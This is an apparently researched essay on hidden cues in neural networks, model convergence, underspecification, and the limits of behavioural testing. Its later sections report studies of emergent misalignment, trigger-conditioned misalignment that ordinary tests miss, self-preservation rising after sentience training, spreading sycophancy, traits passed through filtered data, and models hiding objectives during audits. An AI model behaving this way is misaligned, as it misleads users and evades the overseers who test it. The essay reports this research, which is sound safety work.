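The 2019 experiments on small photographs give a rough estimate of how much a network gains from features that people do not notice. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, roughly doubled the error rate on normal images, which suggests that using these features prevents about half of the errors. The adversarially trained network still got about nine images in ten right, so most of the task does not require them. Adversarial training also makes learning harder in general, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

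People seem to miss most of the information about a patient's sex that a network can find in a retinal photograph. Based on accuracy on single photographs, Korot's network provides about 0.43 bits of information about each patient's sex, while Delavari's trained participants provide about 0.035 bits, one-twelfth as much. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two studies used different photographs and the participants had only a short lesson.

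A hidden cue can also account for nearly all of a model's accuracy on a test and be useless outside it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument, such as one for letting felons vote, and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. The statements might be that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the data to remove such correlations, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. The premise therefore has to be about features that keep working when conditions change.

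Evidence on this question also has to be about features that affect the model's answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's representations whether that model would answer a question correctly, then tested it on other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the test. The models seem to make little use of this information, although they might hold copies of it elsewhere.

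### Whether different concepts make a different kind

The network that adds by turning angles gets the same answers as a child who adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more. The two have the same ability if we define kinds of intelligence by tasks, but they differ if we define them by concepts, because the network uses cosines and the child does not.

No experiment can show which definition is correct, but one may be more useful than the other. Someone who only wants sums can ignore the method, but anyone who wants to predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs needs to know it, because two methods that agree on every familiar case may disagree on new ones, as "green" and "grue" do. That is a good reason to care about concepts, but not a reason to call every difference in concepts a difference in kind. If every such difference counted, the ophthalmologists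 would have acquired a new kind of intelligence in 15 minutes, and every student who learns calculus would acquire one too.

On one view, these models just have something like an extra sense and a larger memory. A bird with four types of color receptor sees contrasts that we cannot, but this alone does not give it a different kind of mind. A language model that beats people at guessing the next word has read far more text than they have. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give this view some support in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary even among people, so it is a mistake to treat thought and cognition as things a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely. They also accept that language models differ from people in how they sense the world, learn and process information.

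The deflationary view is harder to defend when a large difference in quantity changes how a learner works. In Davies and Sankar's model, concepts matter less as data grows. If this is right, a learner with an enormous memory might never form the concepts that a learner with little data depends on, and the two could do the same task in quite different ways.

A compromise is to count a difference as one of kind only if one side cannot learn to use the other's features. This rules out calculus and the five signs in the retina, which people can learn, but might include a sum of 10,000 faint cues. The boundary also depends on which tools people may use, since a person could add up the cues with a calculator or run the network itself.

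### Correlations and causes

Skeptics object that these systems have no understanding of any kind, ours or another. As Mitchell and Krakauer describe the skeptics' argument, language models learn the form of language without its meaning because they have no experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense.

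Mitchell and Krakauer say that human understanding relies on concepts that form causal models. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles (circles on circles that described how planets move) to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, which gave a short causal explanation. Someone with a causal model can work out what would happen if something changed, which correlations alone do not allow. A chest drain predicts a collapsed lung, but a model that has learned only this correlation cannot predict whether removing the drain would cure the patient.

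In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that language models showed only limited signs of the abilities that causal concepts give people. Such a general claim is harder to defend now. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a simple training goal does not imply simple processing. Evolution, for example, selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. They cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, first getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They also note that language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Reasoning in steps takes more than a record of which words occur together, though it is not the same as knowing causes.

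A model's failure on a test can be misleading too. One test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs describes a character who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the character could now see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann cite a later study in which Pi and colleagues found that many such errors arose because the models did not infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Stating this outright corrected many of the errors. The models seemed able to represent a belief but lacked a fact that most people learn by looking.

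Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2026 framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that separates two kinds of account. In accounts based on ability, a system understands if it succeeds at the relevant tasks. In accounts based on internal models, it also needs the right kind of internal model of the world. A language model could meet the first standard and fail the second, so two people could agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it understands.

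### Natural abstractions and foreign concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, implies that models should learn many of the concepts people already have. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Many neural networks trained for prediction do have such a part, for example a single unit or a direction in the representation that responds to trees.

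Wentworth argues that an abstraction summarizes the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree also affects distant things, but so slightly that noise in between drowns out the effect. A predictor with unlimited capacity could track every molecule, but one with limited capacity does better to keep the summary and discard the rest. Finzi and colleagues' limited observer of the Game of Life does much the same. Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple internal counterpart even of human values.

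The hypothesis allows for foreign features, because a model can have a concept of trees and also use thousands of patterns that nobody has named. Non-robust image features fit it less easily. A difference of two brightness levels spread across a photograph is the sort of detail that should disappear at a distance, but an image classifier gets the pixels directly, with no distance and little noise to remove it.

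Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect AGI to learn concepts unlike ours. The world may allow many equally good ways to divide it up, and ours may reflect human needs. Other concepts may be more useful for a given task. And the basic structure of the world may be very different from our picture of it, so a better model would move away from that picture. But unfamiliar concepts may take more computing power than a task needs, as quantum mechanics would for aiming a cannonball.

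Del Rivo expects the outcome to depend on the type of concept. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts many times since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. An AI system beyond human ability would therefore probably invent new mathematics and physics, along with special-purpose concepts like our "pawn" in chess. For everyday objects, Del Rivo thinks there may be no better way to recognize what people call a dog than to use the features people use. In the photograph experiments, the network that used more non-robust features was also more accurate, which is evidence against this view, at least for the networks of 2019. But Del Rivo's claim is about systems at the limit of ability, which those networks had not reached.

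### Whether models converge with one another

If the world favors certain concepts, models that learn from different data should become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that models trained on pictures or texts will converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and texts are like shadows of the same reality.

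To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture i, let Aᵢ be the k pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. Let Bᵢ be the k pictures whose captions the language model places nearest to that picture's caption. The nearest-neighbor score is

average over i of (number of pictures in both Aᵢ and Bᵢ) / k

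With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, chance gives a score of about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbors matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and a perfect 1 is noise or a major difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also analyze an idealized learner that tries to tell things that occur together from random pairs. The similarity it learns between a and b is

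log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the first term is 3 in base-2 logarithms. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these ratios are the same for pictures and for text, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

Real pictures and texts do not match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a picture cannot easily show a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build humanlike systems, which could cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They limit the hypothesis to models that do many tasks well, because a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. Several of the clearest cases of unnoticed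 patterns, including the retina networks, involve systems trained for one purpose, so the hypothesis does not cover them.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It calculates the similarity of every pair of items in each model, not only near neighbors, and then measures how closely the two sets of similarities match after adjusting for averages. A score of 1 means that the two models arrange the items in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

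If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, the expected CKA is

√(d₁ · d₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of items and d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 1,024 items and 200 effective dimensions in each model, this is about 0.20. A representation with more dimensions therefore gets a higher score for no good reason. Deeper models have another advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers mean more chances of a high score.

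Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and finding a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is zero if the original score s is below τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise. For example, an original score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence of growing agreement on the overall arrangement. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle and see it as a refinement of Huh's hypothesis, not a refutation.

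### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the nearest-neighbor result. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbor for a car because the set contains few other cars. With millions of pictures, the vision model may choose a car at the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

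When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1% of the set as neighbors, the score barely changed as the set grew. So the models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information is not the whole problem. The team also found that recent language models no longer became more like vision models as they got better at reasoning tests. They compare the two types of model to animals that perceive the world differently, such as ticks, which sense differences in heat, and bats, which sense echoes. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll called these perceptual worlds *Umwelten*.

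In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that agreement is not only local. They linked all the items in each representation into a single network with no loops and the shortest possible total length, known as a minimum spanning tree. They then counted the links that two models had in common. After correction for chance, this overlap also generally grew with model size. But agreement fell sharply when they required the shared links to have similar lengths. They gave each shared link a weight of

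exp(−|log a − log b| / t)

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for scale, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. With t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39. At that setting, the average corrected score for the trees fell to 35% of its original value, and at t = 0.01 to 5.5%. The models mostly agree on which items belong together, and much less on how far apart they are.

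*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied to all three critiques. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, because otherwise swapping in that link would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so most of You's evidence for global agreement repeats the nearest-neighbor result. Shi and colleagues also point out that looking for ten neighbors in a larger set is a stricter test, since the ten nearest items are then closer together. This explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found.

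Shi and colleagues reply to Gröger and colleagues that the correction can remove or reverse a real trend if the threshold grows faster with model size than the original score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though this family had only three sizes. In the Pythia family, where the original score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend had the same direction as the original in all four families they tested.

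They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. In their own results, these trends are fragile. In one model family, skipping a step that limits extreme values changed the correlation with model size from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbor score. The agreement on broad categories is better established than any claim about how it grows with model size.

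### What agreement between models leaves open

None of these scores compares a model with a person. Models could become more like one another and less like people, and Linsley, Feng and Serre's results are consistent with that. For their one human comparison, Huh and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange colors much as people perceive them. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colors occur near each other in photographs. This supports the idea that predictors can rediscover human categories, but color is a simple case with few dimensions.

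Agreement between models also does not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state correlates with both, so correlation cannot explain why it means "dog" and is mistaken about the horse. Two models could have matching states without this showing what either state represents. The states might match because both models respond to something in how people take photographs.

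One answer, which Landau and Keren favor, is that a state's meaning depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can give a state such a function, so a machine would not need an evolutionary history for its states to have one. Researchers would then have to trace how later stages of a model use its features to find out what those features mean. Similarity scores do not measure this use.

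Usama and Chang compared 16 language models, dividing each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models' internal representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models also resembled each other more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly.

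Models with random weights scored higher with each other (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), so the high scores may largely reflect how engineers build the models. Still, the drop in scores after the decision point suggests that models can take in a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

### What each side would have to show

Showing that models have a different kind of intelligence would require a feature that the model depends on, that keeps working in new conditions, that does not come from the camera or the network, and that people cannot learn even with long and careful teaching. No known case meets all four requirements yet. Non-robust image features were of little use to networks trained without labels, the race signal in X-rays may come partly from the imaging, and people have had only brief lessons in reading retinal images.

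Defenders of the deflationary view would have to show that the gap closes when people and models have similar resources. Researchers could give people more practice, magnified images and a way to add up weak cues, or limit a model to the amount of data a person sees. The retina studies offer some evidence for this view, since people did nearly as well as networks trained on small datasets. But people and networks can get similar scores using different features, so researchers would also have to check whether both make the same mistakes.

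If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, more capable general-purpose models should come to share people's categories, including their finer distinctions, without special training. The color results fit this prediction, but the leveling-off in vision networks does not. Muttenthaler's team also had to train models on human judgments to get the missing levels, which counts against the prediction. Supporters could reply that these networks learned only from photographs and that richer data would bring them closer to people, a claim researchers can test.

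Skeptics need to specify in advance a test that requires a causal model, and predict that larger models will keep failing it. Otherwise they can attribute every success to correlations that nobody has found yet. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that, with models this large, any test might contain complex correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. A better test would let the model intervene in an unfamiliar system and then require it to predict the effect of a change it has never encountered.

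## Predicting a model's behavior from tests

Hidden correlations in a test matter even to someone who doesn't care whether a model understands anything, because two models can get the same score by using different cues and then behave very differently outside the test.

Suppose models A and B diagnose a disease from scans, and half of the patients have the disease. Model A relies on a visible shadow, and model B relies on a faint pattern that nobody has noticed. Each cue gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent. Both models therefore score 95%, but they disagree whenever exactly one cue is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases.

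At a second hospital, the scanner's software smooths away the faint pattern, and that cue now predicts the answer no better than chance. Model A still scores 95%, but model B scores 50%. A third model might use both cues and pick an answer at random when they conflict. It would also score 95% at the first hospital, but 72.5% at the second.

A bigger test at the first hospital would not help, because all three models really do score 95% there. Testing on 100,000 scans instead of 1,000 would only reduce the standard error of each score from about 0.7 percentage points to about 0.07.

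### One training recipe, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a single training recipe can produce models that differ in this way. They call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one it produces may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance events in training.

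Underspecification differs from the usual kind of shortcut, in which the bad cue improves the score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network that uses the marks does better on those photographs. Every well-trained network should then have the same fault. When a training recipe is underspecified, a model without the fault would score just as well, but nothing in the training favors it.

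D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts in an epidemic show only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.6 and D is 2.5, and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 48% in the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two versions, but more precise early counts would not.

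The team then trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random seeds. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

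The networks also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. This comparison exaggerates the effect because, for the kinds of object that appear in both collections, they disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs. The networks were also right on only 26% of ObjectNet, and models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. The pixelation result is better evidence because the networks' accuracy in that test varied with the seed.

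Similar differences appeared in systems meant for practical use. The AUC of ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. One hundred language models that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on their test, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Good scores did not require stereotypes, since the models with stronger associations were only slightly more accurate, if at all.

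Another system predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test and the choice of tests done with it depend on the patient, but also on staff routines, which differ between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds then changed many of their decisions, and the changes in one were mostly for different patients or times than the changes in the other. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so including it had been unnecessary.

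Linear models can have this problem too. The team built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genes. Each model used a different selection from groups of genetic variants that usually occur together. The models did about equally well on British people, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether passing a single difficult test shows that a model has learned the right thing. They used language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and measured each model on its ordinary test and on seven other datasets at many points during training. For each of the seven datasets, they predicted the model's score from its ordinary test score and calculated how far the actual score was above or below the prediction.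 They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together for pairs of datasets.

The study found no general pattern. For some models, doing better than expected on one dataset went with doing better on another, while for other models, results on the same two datasets moved in opposite directions. OPT 30B averaged 86.0% on one dataset it had not been trained on and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The study covers only one task and older models that learned from at most 128 examples, so newer models may be more consistent. But its results agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues, who found mostly weak correlations between stress tests, which test a model outside its ordinary conditions.

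### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Networks can detect race in chest X-rays, but Glocker and colleagues pointed out that a diagnostic network may contain this information without using it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that networks use it. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and other settings, and compared the results.

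For each network, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could predict patients' age, race or sex from the network's representations. They also measured the fairness gap, the difference between groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. That error rate is the share of patients with the disease that the network misses if it detects a disease, or the share of ill patients that it labels healthy if it identifies healthy X-rays.

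Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when networks identified healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race when they detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when they detected a collapsed lung. These correlations are better evidence that networks use demographic information than recovering race from a single network, but some settings might increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other.

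Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the gaps. Some methods gave more weight in training to the group on which the network performed worst, and others penalized the network if its representations revealed a patient's group. For new patients from the same hospital, both approaches could nearly close the gap with little loss of AUC. But among networks that identified healthy X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the real ones.

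The corrections often failed to carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, the networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. A new gap can also appear at another hospital. One network trained on CheXpert, a Californian collection, wrongly cleared ill men and women at about the same rate on X-rays from that collection, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

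Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and patient group, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap on local patients. One possible reason is that a network can achieve equal error rates by balancing several cues in a way that works for the local patients but fails for others. A network that never learned the demographic cue would depend less on that balance.

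Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train their own models. When the study appeared in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on outside data before approving such a model.

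### How people predict language models

A hospital can test a diagnostic network on the task it will perform, but a language model has so many uses that people usually try a few questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such responses about questions from 79 kinds of task.

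For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed regular patterns. A small language model trained on the responses predicted whether people would revise an estimate with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These habits may suit human experts better than they suit language models. A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, but a model might not be able to. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it gets everything right. If they trust the second with all three kinds of problem equally often, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything the first can and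 more.

Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight real models. Let y be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be a person's confidence, between 0 and 1, that it will. The score for one question is

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α is the importance of avoiding wrong answers. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. After rescaling so that the maximum was 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B had 0.392. When mistakes were costly, people's overconfidence in the most capable model outweighed its greater ability.

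The difference at the 99% threshold is small, and the confidence figures are estimates from the small language model. Each participant also saw only one earlier answer, and people have had much more experience with language models since then. The calculus example, which does not depend on any of this, shows that a better model can do worse in practice if its failures are harder to foresee.

Experience with a particular model can help a forecaster. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a "Behavior Forecaster" trained to predict another model's behavior, including how consistent that model's answers would be if it were run again. The forecaster did better than two frontier models that only read each case, even on a type of fact-checking question left out of its training. For a new dataset, the researchers trained it for up to about 600 more steps, but its forecasts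 of consistency remained weaker on one of the three datasets they tried.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's behavior becomes harder to predict when developers train it further. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models became misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the other, from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, and the models started to behave as if they were in the 19th century on other topics too.

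Ordinary tests can miss such a change. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of the code experiment in which the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. The resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger appeared, so tests without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

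Researchers have since asked whether they can predict these effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, they found that approximately

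Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers a and b depend on the pair of subjects. If a were −1 and b were 0.6, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 16% of the time. At 90% for medicine, the figure would be 41%.

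For a given pair of subjects, much the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different companies. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers changed the slope, and unsafe behavior spread less. But sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread to other subjects almost completely, whichever layers the team trained.

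The line is useful for forecasting, but it has exceptions. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the line typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe advice. In one case, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Before anyone can use the line, they also have to think of both subjects and test other models on them to measure it.

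Hunter and colleagues studied less obvious connections between 24 traits in three models. They trained each model to show one trait at a time and measured the side effects on the other 23. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation by an average of 1.10 standard deviations of its adjusted test scores. Training it to be cooperative raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, although correlations between human traits would suggest a decrease.

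They then compared several ways to forecast the side effects. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the side effects that occurred, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the observed side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
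| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its most successful instructions | 0.35 |
| Training the same model on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Running a similar experiment gave the best forecasts, and reasoning about the traits did much less well. The second row suggests that many side effects had little to do with the trait in question. Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on almost anything seemed to undo part of its earlier training and make it more like the original model. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and caution that examples of one trait always carry subtle cues about others.

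The outcome also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning, so nobody can predict it from the training examples alone. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched several times over the course of the original training. These results are consistent with the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because that line predicts one behavior from another after fine-tuning.

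A model's internals may already contain some of the information needed to predict how further training will change its behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Behavioral Couplings* reports that training on documents about a character can link two of the character's behaviors. The link may have little visible effect until someone fine-tunes the model on one behavior and the other appears too. A behavioral test before that fine-tuning could easily miss the link.

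### Cues nobody saw and cues people misjudged

Model B's failure at the second hospital has a different cause from the bird-name result. Nobody could have predicted the failure, because nobody knew that the faint pattern existed. Anyone could see what the bird-name examples had in common, but it was surprising how much the model generalized from them. "Use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the 19th century" both fit the examples, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far.

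These failures call for different precautions. People can list some of the ways a model might extend a visible cue and test each one, as Mukherjee and colleagues did with unsafe advice. But reading the data does not suggest what to test when the cue is invisible. The clearest case is in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, where misalignment passed through lists of numbers that the researchers had already filtered.

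Some failures are hard to classify. The times of the blood tests were visible in the hospital records, but it is unclear which cues made some image networks handle pixelation better than others. Fine-tuning can also involve both kinds of cue. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples written by three other models. Its traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the examples, with a correlation of 0.90 for one writer, 0.71 for another and 0.38 for the third, which was no better than chance. The Llama model therefore seems to have learned something about the writer from the examples, as well as the intended trait. The experiment did not test whether a careful reader could have noticed this information in the examples.

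### Tests in which the cues disagree

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing a model's results for different groups, testing it on data from changed conditions, and altering individual inputs to see whether the answer changes. Such tests are most informative when the cues the model might be using would lead to different answers.

Among 1,000 scans from the first hospital, the shadow and the faint pattern conflict in about 95. Someone who could measure both cues could pick out those scans and see which cue each model follows. Model A would always follow the shadow and model B the faint pattern, so a few scans would be enough to tell them apart. But someone who did not know about the faint pattern could not find those scans, and the 50 or so mistakes each model makes would look to them like ordinary errors.

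In the usual training data, when one sentence contains every word of a second, the first often implies the second. HANS, a test for language models, contains pairs in which that rule fails. For instance, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 models that scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their HANS scores varied much more, and the correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests was only 0.07. HANS could expose the difference because its designers already suspected that models relied on shared words.

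If no suitable cases exist, researchers can sometimes make them. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited real chest X-rays to add one named condition, such as a lung mass, while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. The team then ran several existing diagnostic models on the original and edited X-rays. Adding one condition changed the models' scores for all the other conditions, as if any sign of illness counted as evidence for every disease.

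However, the edits were imperfect. For most of the other conditions the team asked for, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images, so some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart were probably correct. The hernia scores are harder to justify, since adding fluid in the lungs should not make a hernia more likely.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. It relied less on unrelated conditions and generally diagnosed more accurately than a similar model trained only on real X-rays. But each edited image had only one added condition, and the new model partly replaced the old shortcut with another, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present.

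All these tests begin with a candidate, such as shared words or a lung mass. Testing on random inputs does not require one, but it is likely to miss rare conditions. If a model makes no serious errors on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.1%. But a trigger that occurs in one input in a million has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in the test.

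Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a related argument about AI regulation. They accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has some ability. But such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. The same problem can arise without concealment. Model B scores as well as model A at the first hospital, and an auditor who has never heard of the faint pattern has no reason to build the test that would distinguish them.

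## Auditing for patterns nobody has named

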